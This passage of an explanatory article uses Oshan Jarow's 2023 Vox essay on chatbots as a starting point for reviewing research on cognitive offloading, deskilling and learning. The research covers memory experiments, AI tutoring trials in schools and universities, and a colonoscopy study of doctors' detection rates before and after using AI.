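# Oshan Jarow on AI, Cognitive Offloading and Human Thinking Skills

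## Oshan Jarow and his argument about AI and human thinking

Oshan Jarow writes about economics and consciousness, and worked until January 2025 for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. In early 2023 he wrote an article there about how chatbots might change the people who talk to them. The article relates to the larger question of whether people who hand mental work to artificial intelligence (AI) become worse at reasoning, learning, or skills they already have.

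Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or a physical action to reduce the mental work a task demands. Writing a shopping list is a simple example, and having a chatbot draft a letter is a more recent one. Evan Risko, who studies offloading at the University of Waterloo, told Time (2026) that it has begun to extend to activities people had thought of as "cognitively ours".

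Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) trace much of the public worry to the intuition that people who offload work to AI will become less capable of doing it alone. They distinguish between skills and basic cognitive abilities, either of which could decline. A skill is a learned ability to do a kind of task, such as algebra or reading a medical scan, and people maintain it through practice. A basic cognitive ability is a general capacity that many skills draw on, such as working memory, which holds information in mind while a person uses it. Someone who has not done long division for years may be slow at it but have the same working memory, so the loss of a skill does not by itself show a decline in basic cognitive ability.

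Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. The word also has an older, industrial sense, in which a job stops requiring a skill even though the worker may still have it. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, dates the concern to the late 19th century, when factory machinery replaced human labour on a large scale and specific knowledge and roles disappeared. With AI, the worry extends to expert judgement. Janet Frances Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told the magazine that unchecked deskilling can erode both individual expertise and organisations' capacity. A student who lets a chatbot do the algebra from the first lesson is a separate case, because they have no skill to lose and the question is whether they learned anything.

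### Jarow's work at Vox

Jarow has a degree in economics and philosophy. According to National Observer's author biography, *Oshan Jarow*, he is a staff writer at Future Perfect who covers political economy and consciousness studies, including guaranteed income, shorter workweeks, meditation and psychedelics. Before that he co-founded the Library of Economic Possibility, a project to spread knowledge of economic policy, and hosted the podcast Musing Mind. He also helped open a restaurant in New York's Hudson Valley. In an earlier Product Hunt profile, *Oshan Jarow*, he called himself a fellow with the Future Perfect team and said he was interested in how the worlds people build shape what they experience.

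Bryan Walsh (2024), the editor of Future Perfect, says it covers the policies, people and innovations that could make the future better for everyone. He includes AI among its subjects, "for better and for worse".

On January 10, 2025, Jarow (2025) announced on Bluesky that it was his last day at Vox, where he had just finished a five-part series on advanced meditation. Over the next three months, his posts linked to new essays on his Substack, including one on the "abundance agenda" in American politics, but to no new Vox articles. There is no sign that he wrote for Vox again, so any study published after that January came too late to inform his work there.

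No known Vox article by Jarow directly addresses whether using AI erodes reasoning, learning or skill. The articles in a partial list on the media database Prowly, *Oshan Jarow*, are mostly about meditation, psychedelic drugs and cash benefits. One title mentions AI, "Artificial intelligence isn't a good argument for basic income", but that article concerns a trial, backed by OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman, that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. Vox published an article on AI's effects on thinking in 2025, "How your brain changes when you outsource it to AI", but it was written by Celia Ford, not Jarow.

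That leaves the chatbot article of early 2023 as the nearest thing to a statement of his position.

### From ELIZA to Bing

Microsoft had just added an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Under its code name, Sydney, the chatbot became notorious for strange outbursts, including declarations of love to some users and hostility to others. To Jarow, the program was producing the kind of thing people write online because it had been trained on enormous quantities of online text, and he saw no sign that it was conscious. He called it a mirror and asked how looking into it would affect people.

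His main evidence came from a much older program. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method of listening and restating what the client says without offering advice. ELIZA scanned each typed message for a keyword and turned it into a question, so a message containing "mother" might prompt a question about how the user felt about their mother. If the program found no keyword, it gave a stock prompt such as "tell me more".

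Weizenbaum had meant to show how shallow a computer's grasp of conversation was, but users concluded that the program understood them. They spent hours in private exchanges with it, and Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue alone. He published an explanation of how the program worked, expecting this to dispel the illusion, but it did not. The prospect of automating therapy excited some psychiatrists. The tendency to read understanding into such a program later became known as "the ELIZA effect".

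Jarow moved almost directly from ELIZA to Bing. Salon (2023) describes the improvements in the chatbots between them as incremental compared with what large language models made possible. These models, which power Bing's chatbot and ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and build an answer one word at a time by estimating which word is likely to come next. In Jarow's view, this changed the relationship between user and chatbot, because ELIZA could only return a user's own words, while a language model draws on other people's and its suggestions influence how the user writes and thinks.

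Put as premises and a conclusion, the part of his argument that bears on thinking runs like this:

1. People use chatbots to help them think and to put their thoughts into words.
2. Language models, by their nature, suggest predictable language.
3. People who lean on them too heavily will take over that predictability, and so lose some of the variety and creativity that come from the effort of expressing experience for oneself.
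4. Companies can make a great deal of money from AI that steers people towards more predictable behaviour, so commercial pressure will push the same way.
5. People should therefore examine what these systems may do to them, and consider restraint, before the technology spreads much further.

On this account, people hand the wording of their thoughts to a chatbot and so get less practice at finding words. Jarow did not say that they will be unable to write or reason once the chatbot is gone. He did warn of a blind faith that handing capabilities and responsibilities to machines is basically harmless. That warning is close to the worry about deskilling, but he did not name a skill that would decay or say how long that would take.

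The gap matters for testing Jarow's argument, because a poor result on a test for one kind of loss would not settle whether the other had occurred. Someone might still write fluently without a chatbot but have drifted towards stock phrases, or might lose fluency but keep an unusual style. A researcher can detect a loss of fluency by measuring how well people write without the chatbot. To detect a drift towards stock phrases, the researcher would have to compare the variety of writing across many people, then check whether any narrowing persists after they stop using the chatbot.

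### How strong the argument is

The second premise is imprecise. A language model estimates which words are likely given the text before them, so an unusual prompt can make unusual words likely. Chatbots also commonly pick among several candidate words instead of always taking the most likely one. Text can be predictable in this technical sense without being bland. It is still plausible that many people who type similar requests get similar prose back, and Jarow's point holds in that weaker form.

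The argument depends most on the third premise, but he cited no study to support it. This is partly because ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, so hardly anyone could have measured how regular use affected a person's thinking. The ELIZA story shows that people readily form attachments to a simple program and credit it with understanding, which is a good reason to expect misplaced trust in a far more fluent one. But it does not make up for the missing evidence, and none of the anecdotes involves a user who became worse at anything.

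Jarow's concern about lost skill is also in some tension with the argument of Weizenbaum, whom he cited in support. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. This argument rests on what machines lack, so it would hold even if users kept all their skills, and it would weaken if machines became wise. The worry about lost skill instead grows as machines improve, because people with better tools have fewer occasions to do the work themselves. Weizenbaum also made a stronger claim, that a computer could never understand matters such as love and loneliness because that understanding depends on being human. Progress in AI would not weaken this claim, but the claim does not concern human skill either.

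Jarow drew another part of his case from Michael Sacasas, an independent scholar of technology, who claimed that people treat machines as human because they do not want to be alone, and that chatbots seem finely tuned to exploit this. Jarow added that American culture is growing lonelier, which would make people easier to exploit. This claim about emotional dependence could help explain why someone returns to a chatbot more often than the work requires, though neither writer tied it to a decline in reasoning.

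Jarow's recommendations were general. He wanted people to study the consequences of chatbots at least until they better understood what they were building and how it might change them. He did not call for a ban, and he acknowledged benefits, including wider access to education and help with cover letters for applicants writing in a second language. He used the phrase "too heavily" but set no clearer threshold, and he gave no advice on how a student or an office worker should divide a task with a chatbot.

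That threshold may vary from person to person. Time raises the possibility that experts, and people high in what psychologists call "need for cognition" (enjoyment of thinking for its own sake), can use AI as a thought partner without becoming less thoughtful. If that is right, the same hour with a chatbot could harm one user but not another, and an average across all users could hide the difference.

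## What happens to memory and skill when a tool does the mental work

Jarow's argument assumes that people who let a tool do part of their thinking get less practice at it and lose something as a result. Psychologists have studied this process in detail, mostly with tools far simpler than a chatbot. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviews that research, covering what leads people to hand mental work to a tool and how this affects their thinking.

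### From a shopping list to a chatbot

Before writing a list, people judge whether it is worth the effort. A shopper who needs two things may trust memory, while one who needs twenty will probably write them down. People often make this choice sensibly. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants who could save some word pairs on a computer before a memory test saved the hardest ones.

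But the choice depends on how good people believe their memory is. In the interview *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, told Laura Mickes that people set reminders when they think their memory will fail, which is not always when it will. In one of his experiments, participants' predictions of their own scores had almost no relation to their actual scores (a correlation of 0.01), but those who expected to do badly still set more reminders.

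People also tend to use reminders too much. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, describe a task in which participants earn 10 points for each instruction they remember unaided, or fewer points for each if they use reminders. Someone who remembers 55% of the instructions unaided and all of them with reminders would earn an average of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points per instruction from memory, so this person should accept reminders at 6 points and refuse them at 5. Participants across several studies chose reminders more often than would have maximized their points. The habit can also persist, with people offloading more if an earlier task allowed it, according to *Get the unbalance right* (2026).

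The immediate benefit is large. In the same task, participants typically get 50–60% of the instructions right from memory and 90–100% with reminders.

People who rely on a tool to remember something can remember less of it when the tool is gone. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, had 40 students type out word lists and use them in two memory tests, so that they learned to trust the lists. Before a third list of 48 words, the researchers warned half the students that they would not have it at the test. The other half expected to have it, but the researchers withheld it from everyone. The students who expected the list recalled far fewer words than those who were warned, and recognised 68% of the words when they saw them again, against 85%. They also recalled fewer of the categories the words came from, so a shopper who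 loses a list may forget that they needed fruit, as well as which fruit. A second experiment with 40 more students gave similar results.

The likely reason is that people put less effort into learning what they expect to look up. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested this by asking people to copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window to another, with only one window visible at a time. Some participants had to wait two seconds whenever they looked back at the original. They looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the pictures better in a surprise test. In a later experiment, the researchers forced some participants to look back as often as possible but told them that a memory test was coming, and these participants almost completely avoided the usual memory loss. The harm to memory therefore seems to depend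 on whether people still try to learn the material.

These experiments measured memory for particular words and pictures after a single session. Someone who forgets a list has not become worse at remembering lists in general. A skill would fade only if the person repeatedly handed over the same kind of work to a tool.

AI lets people hand over more kinds of mental work. Pillay writes in Time that notebooks replace memory, calculators replace computation and maps replace navigation, while AI can also summarise, analyse, generate ideas and make decisions. A shopping list only stores what the shopper has already chosen, but a chatbot can also plan the week's meals and choose the ingredients. The shopper then misses practice at planning and choosing as well as remembering.

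In one experiment that Cash and colleagues describe, participants learned about a topic through either a Google search or an AI tool, then wrote advice to a friend without any technology. Those who had used AI spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and readers rated it as less helpful. The less distinctive writing is close to what Jarow feared, because people produced it unaided. The result does not show a lasting change in how they write, though, since they may have had less to say about that topic.

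When people start using AI may also matter. Pillay reports an experiment in which researchers at the universities of Chicago and Toronto asked people to analyse documents and argue a case. When participants had enough time, those who used AI from the start did worse, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the AI's initial framing. Those who thought the problem through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. But when time was short, using AI from the start improved performance.

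### Why skills may fade while basic abilities hold

Cash and colleagues expect repeated offloading to harm skills more than basic cognitive abilities. They draw on more than a century of research showing that people acquire skills through practice and that continued use protects against forgetting. If AI does all the practice, a beginner should learn less and an expert should slowly get worse. They also cite direct evidence, including a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

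Cash and colleagues make a more indirect case about basic abilities, based on research into cognitive training, in which people repeat demanding mental exercises to try to improve their thinking in general. People usually get better at the exercises but benefit little elsewhere. A review that Cash and colleagues cite concluded that any limited gains come mainly from using mental resources more efficiently, with little sign that the resources themselves increase. They reason that if months of extra exercise barely raise a capacity such as working memory, less exercise may barely lower it.

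This last step is theoretical. Cash and colleagues cite no study that measured working memory before and after years of AI use, and a capacity that is hard to raise could still be easier to lower. They mention schooling as a possible exception, since it seems to raise basic abilities modestly. If it does, years of handing mental work to AI might undo some of that gain, especially in early childhood, but they leave this question open.

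### A survey of AI use and critical thinking

Many worries about AI concern critical thinking, which means analysing and evaluating claims before accepting them. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed people in the United Kingdom, recruited mainly through social media, and kept 666 of 669 responses. Nearly half of these participants had a doctorate, so they were far from typical of the population. They answered 23 questions, most on a six-point scale, and Gerlich also interviewed 50 of them.

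People who reported using AI more also had lower critical thinking scores. Gerlich argued that cognitive offloading partly explains, or mediates, this link. In this account, AI use leads people to offload more, which leads them to think less critically. Gerlich put the total association at −0.42 and attributed −0.25 of it, or about 60%, to offloading, which did not explain the remaining −0.17.

That calculation assumes an order of events that Gerlich's one-time survey cannot establish, because it measured AI use, offloading and critical thinking together. People who already dislike checking sources may find AI more attractive. Another factor, such as education, may also influence both AI use and critical thinking. Participants with more education used AI less and scored higher on critical thinking. A separate analysis took education into account, but it could not rule out every other difference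 between people or show which change came first. Gerlich called for experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

The questions are a bigger problem. Gerlich says they drew partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, which has people work through problems, but the published questionnaire contains no such problems. Participants rated themselves on eight items, such as how often they compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Half of these items are about information from AI, so someone who trusts AI and uses it a lot would tend to score low even if they reason carefully about everything else. The offloading questions cover search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, and none mentions chatbots.

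The paper also gives two different correlations between AI use and critical thinking, −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another, and Gerlich does not explain the difference. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation two measures have in common, which is 24% for the first figure and 46% for the second.

In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) to fix another error, a table about "deep thinking activities", such as reading books and solving puzzles, that duplicated the table about critical thinking. According to the notice, the conclusions are unaffected. However, the new table's figures for education still match those in the critical thinking table, apart from rounding, and two different outcomes should almost never produce identical results. The survey is therefore weak evidence even for the size of the association, and it does not show that AI use harmed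 anyone's reasoning.

### Judging the news with and without a chatbot

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came closer to measuring a change by testing the same people repeatedly. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues followed 67 adults in the United States and Britain for four weeks. They presented the study at a conference in April 2026.

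Participants attended sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks. In each session, they first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. After discussing the items with a chatbot, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the correct answer, they judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

The chatbot improved people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average while they were using it. The test favoured the chatbot, because the researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six it got wrong.

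Participants' accuracy on the new items at the end of each session declined over the month and was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones, while accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

If participants had lost the skill, they should also have done worse at the start of the later sessions, before they saw the chatbot. Their accuracy at that stage was 6.8 points lower in week four, but the uncertainty ranged from a drop of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result is compatible with either a moderate decline or none. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop after chatbot use came at least partly from short-term dependence or tiredness, with some recovery between sessions. No comparison group did the same task without AI, so participants might also have declined because they were bored by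 the third session. A bored person who calls most items real would miss more fakes but still do well on real news.

After two sessions with an accurate chatbot, participants were no better at judging news on their own. Yet 18 of the 67 began as sceptics and came to believe that the AI had taught them something. Anku Rani, one of the study's lead researchers, told Mansoor in *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* that people feel they are improving when research shows they are not. Mansoor also writes that participants became worse when they relied on AI too much, but the study did not test whether heavier use did more harm, because everyone followed the same schedule.

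People tended to do better on new fake items after conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, even though those questions did not seem to help during the conversation. This fits the idea that people learn more when they do some of the mental work themselves. But the correlation was modest (0.29), and the researchers examined many conversational strategies, so the finding could be due to chance.

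### Writing, calculators and the extended mind

People have long worried that tools weaken thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who feared that writing would make people forgetful, and people later had similar fears about calculators and arithmetic. Gilbert told Pillay that the argument is so "well-worn" that anyone who makes it again needs a good reason why this time is different. He thinks maps reduced people's incentive to memorise routes but not their capacity to do so.

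Gilbert's objection is strongest against the fear that AI will damage basic abilities. It applies less to skills, and some earlier worries about those were justified. The University of Waterloo's *Evan Risko on how technology affects the way we think* (2016) cites studies showing that people get worse at flying a plane manually or finding their way in new places as they rely more on automation and satellite navigation. It also says that no study had yet found that memory capacity was shrinking. People often accept the loss of a skill because the tool does the job well enough.

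Calculators are almost always right, so their users rarely need to check the answers by hand. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that chatbots differ because they make mistakes. Users need expertise to notice those mistakes, and they build expertise through the effort that AI lets them skip. This argument weakens as AI becomes more accurate at a task, and so more like a calculator.

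Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* summarises the "extended mind" theory of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a person's mind includes the tools that help them think as well as their brain. In their best-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, testing him without it is unfair, and it might also be unfair to test someone without AI if they always work with it.

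Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind because he always has it, can use it easily and trusts what he wrote there. A chatbot may be just as convenient, but it produces claims that the user has never considered. Trust can also be misplaced with simpler tools. In the experiments reported in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly added items to information that participants had saved. Participants rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the added items as part of the original information. Even if a tool is part of someone's mind, they may need enough unaided skill to tell when it is wrong.

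Clark now sees a difference between AI and older tools. He told Pillay that AI "certainly isn't a notebook" and compared using it to being in a long-term couple, a think tank or a sports team. He also distinguished delegating work to AI from cooperating with it. In the best case, he said, people's prompts improve the AI's answers, and those answers help people write better prompts.

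## What students learn when they use AI

A teacher who marks an assignment sees only the finished work. If the student used a chatbot, the mark reflects what the student can do with its help. The chatbot can raise that mark while lowering the student's score on an exam taken without it, because it may do the work that would have taught the student something.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, where students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute maths sessions. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Others used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4,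 but gave hints instead of answers. The rest practised without AI. Afterwards, everyone took a test alone.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher during practice than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the later test, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than those without AI. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as the students without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

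These percentages are relative to the scores of students without AI. If the average effects applied to a hypothetical student who would score 30 out of 100 without AI, both in practice and on the test, GPT Base would raise the practice score to about 44 and lower the test score to about 25. GPT Tutor would raise the practice score to about 68 and leave the test score near 30. A teacher who saw only the practice work would think the student with GPT Tutor had learned far more than a classmate without AI, but the two would score about the same on the test.

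Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The results for GPT Tutor support this, since the same model did little harm when it gave hints instead of answers. But the hints didn't improve learning, even though practice scores more than doubled. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so they had little reason to study differently.

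The trial was short and used a model that is now several generations old. A more accurate chatbot would probably raise practice scores further, but it would not give students more reason to work through the problems themselves.

A newer paper, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), found a similar gap among students learning mathematical proof. Researchers randomly gave 75 students access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework, after adjustment for earlier homework. On a midterm without AI, the early group averaged 69.95 and the later group 71.52. After adjustment for a previous midterm, the early group was 2.47 points behind, with an uncertainty range from 5.60 points behind to 0.66 ahead. Higher homework scores therefore did not lead to clearly higher exam scores, and the early group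 may have learned slightly less.

There is also non-experimental evidence. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily do for them, and did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they had retained. Other things changed over those ten years, but the pattern is what one would expect if students were skipping useful practice.

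### Essays and brain activity

For their 2025 paper *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 adults write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. They recorded the participants' brain activity while they wrote, using electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG).

*PAUSE* reports that the ChatGPT users had the weakest neural connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain vary together. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

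The poor recall fits the earlier experiments on offloading, since someone who accepts a sentence from ChatGPT doesn't have to compose it. Poor recall matters if the essay was supposed to teach the writer about a topic.

Lower connectivity is harder to interpret. Writing with ChatGPT takes less work than writing alone, so brain activity would probably differ even if the person could still write just as well without it. To show damage, researchers would need to find that ChatGPT users later wrote or reasoned worse on their own than similar people who had not used it.

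The last session came closest to such a test. Former ChatGPT users wrote without the tool and remained less engaged. However, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants were left by then. Those who stayed may have differed from those who dropped out. People who had written unaided in earlier sessions had also had more practice at it, which could explain a difference even if ChatGPT did no harm.

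Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt", which suggests a harm that builds up over time. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argued for a more conservative interpretation in a comment on the paper. The recall result deserves more weight than the brain recordings because it shows what participants could or could not do.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomized trials published in 2026 tested purpose-built AI tutors and produced very different results. Studies of ordinary ChatGPT or of a few practice sessions can't show what such a tutor does over a longer course of teaching.

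Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built maths lessons around Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied remedial maths students in Tennessee who used the practice website Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) studied an assistant that the University of Maryland had added to its course website.

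| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Low-scoring students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Random assignment | Half the maths classes in each school and grade | One or two of the three grades in each school | 15 of 30 instructors |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, some with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
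| Actual use | About 15 hours per class | Median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students tried it |
| Measure | Separate maths test | District maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course; −0.29 across all courses |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students are within one standard deviation of the average. The Sierra Leone gain would move a student from the middle of the group, the 50th percentile, to about the 60th. The Tennessee gain would move the same student to about the 53rd, and the larger Maryland loss would move them down to about the 36th.

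Converting these effects into months of learning can make them look more precise than they are. Google equates 0.26 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the research organisation Accelerate equated 0.11 standard deviations with three months in a study of an Arizona maths tutor called Goblins. At Accelerate's rate, the Sierra Leone gain would equal about seven months.

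The Maryland result provides little evidence about how using an AI tutor affects students, because only about 15% of students with access ever tried the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such light use can hardly have caused such a large drop. Simple arithmetic supports him. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations came from 15% of the students, each of them would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to the bottom 1%.

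The assistant may also have affected grades by leading students to think they were allowed to use other chatbots, which they could already access, or by changing how instructors taught. The two groups of instructors, with only 15 in each, may also have marked differently by chance. Liu and colleagues found that participation in online course activities, including quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Where those activities counted towards the grade, lower participation could have reduced it regardless of what students had learned. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, said the study had no clear findings.

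### Why the results differ

One of the clearest differences between the trials is how much students used the AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers scheduled time with Gemini, and 69% of students in those classes reached the requested 12 hours. In Tennessee, students had scheduled time for maths practice but could ignore the tutor, and the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use the technology as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

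Oreopoulos and Low also found that the Tennessee gains were similar to those expected from Khan Academy without AI, so ordinary practice could account for them. In a related experiment with one class, they found that AI help made students more likely to answer the next question correctly but had a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later. The Turkish trial showed the same gap between assisted performance and learning.

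Arizona students who solved at least two Goblins problems a week did better on a year-end test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. But the amount of use wasn't assigned at random, so Goblins may not have caused the difference. As Barshay points out, the students who used it more may simply have been more motivated.

The design of the tool also matters, but it cannot fully explain the results. Khanmigo withheld answers, and Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages in Sierra Leone, yet the estimated gains from the two tools differed considerably. In Maryland, the assistant gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors ended the term with its tutoring mode switched on.

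Teachers in Sierra Leone set the goal of each lesson, wrote opening prompts, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and then led a class discussion. The comparison classes continued with their usual lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the pair work and discussion. Google acknowledges that the teachers were as essential as the technology. Qualified teachers are also scarce in Sierra Leone, which may have left more room for improvement than in Tennessee, where some comparison students already used other maths software.

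A larger university trial also suggests that teachers can help students learn with AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science, technology and maths classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses and could refine them after student feedback. Learning improved, so Maryland's result does not show that AI tutoring generally fails at universities.

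The trials in Sierra Leone and Tennessee also measured learning with maths tests, while the Maryland trial used grades, which can reflect attendance or coursework as well as knowledge. Some of the variation in results may be chance. The uncertainty range for Sierra Leone is 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect there could be as small as the one in Tennessee. Because the three trials differ in so many ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The evidence favours planned classroom use over simply giving students access, but it does not show how much the AI itself contributed.

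Jarow's article said little about students, but it listed wider access to education among the benefits of chatbots. The Sierra Leone trial supports that claim, although stronger students gained more. Each extra standard deviation in a student's starting score added about 0.195 to the gain. By that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. The Turkish results broadly fit Jarow's warning about relying too heavily on chatbots, but maths scores don't measure whether students' writing became more predictable, which was his more specific fear.

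### Losing a skill and never learning it

The 17% gap in Turkey is between students who practised with AI and classmates who practised without it. The students were still learning the topics, so the trial shows that those who used AI acquired less skill than they otherwise would have. It does not show deskilling, which is the loss of skills people already have.

The three tutoring trials also mostly concern learning something new. In Sierra Leone, researchers tested students before and after the lessons to measure progress through the curriculum, but did not check whether students had lost skills they already had. The MIT participants could presumably write essays before the study began, but the published accounts of lower engagement do not establish that they became worse at it. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to measure people's skills before they relied on AI, then test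 them again without it after they had used it for some time.

For a student, never learning a skill may be a more serious problem than losing one. An adult who has forgotten algebra may recover it with practice, but a student who never practiced it has to start from the beginning. High marks on homework done with AI could also hide the problem until an exam.

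## What workers can still do after relying on AI

Experienced workers may lose skills through lack of practice, and someone who reviews AI output may stop checking it carefully. Newcomers face the same problem as students, because AI may do the routine tasks that would have taught them the job.

### Doctors before and after AI

A study of colonoscopies in Poland compared the same doctors' unaided work before and after they began using AI, which makes it close to a direct test of deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous, so doctors remove them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

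In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marked suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years.

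| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. News reports such as Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* describe the same result as a drop of roughly 20% from the original rate. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas were rare, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect a change.

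Besides starting to use AI, the doctors took on more work. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could have left doctors tired or short of time. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, so they could not check whether doctors were rushing.

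The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period gives way to a more ordinary one. The study did not include similar centres that had not introduced AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

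The doctors' detection rate with AI was also lower than expected. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors had kept their skill and nothing else had changed, their rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. It was 25.3%, although the shortfall could be due to chance. Deskilling might explain it, but so might busier doctors or patients with fewer adenomas.

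Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time for reasons unrelated to AI. They suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them look for polyps. A lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient in either case.

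Another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, suggests the opposite. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "a reassuring signal". Doctors could plausibly learn from a system that keeps showing them polyps they would have missed.

### Checking AI's work

Office workers often use AI to produce a draft or an answer and then decide whether to accept it. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University studied how much thought people put into that decision. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), they surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of tasks done with it.

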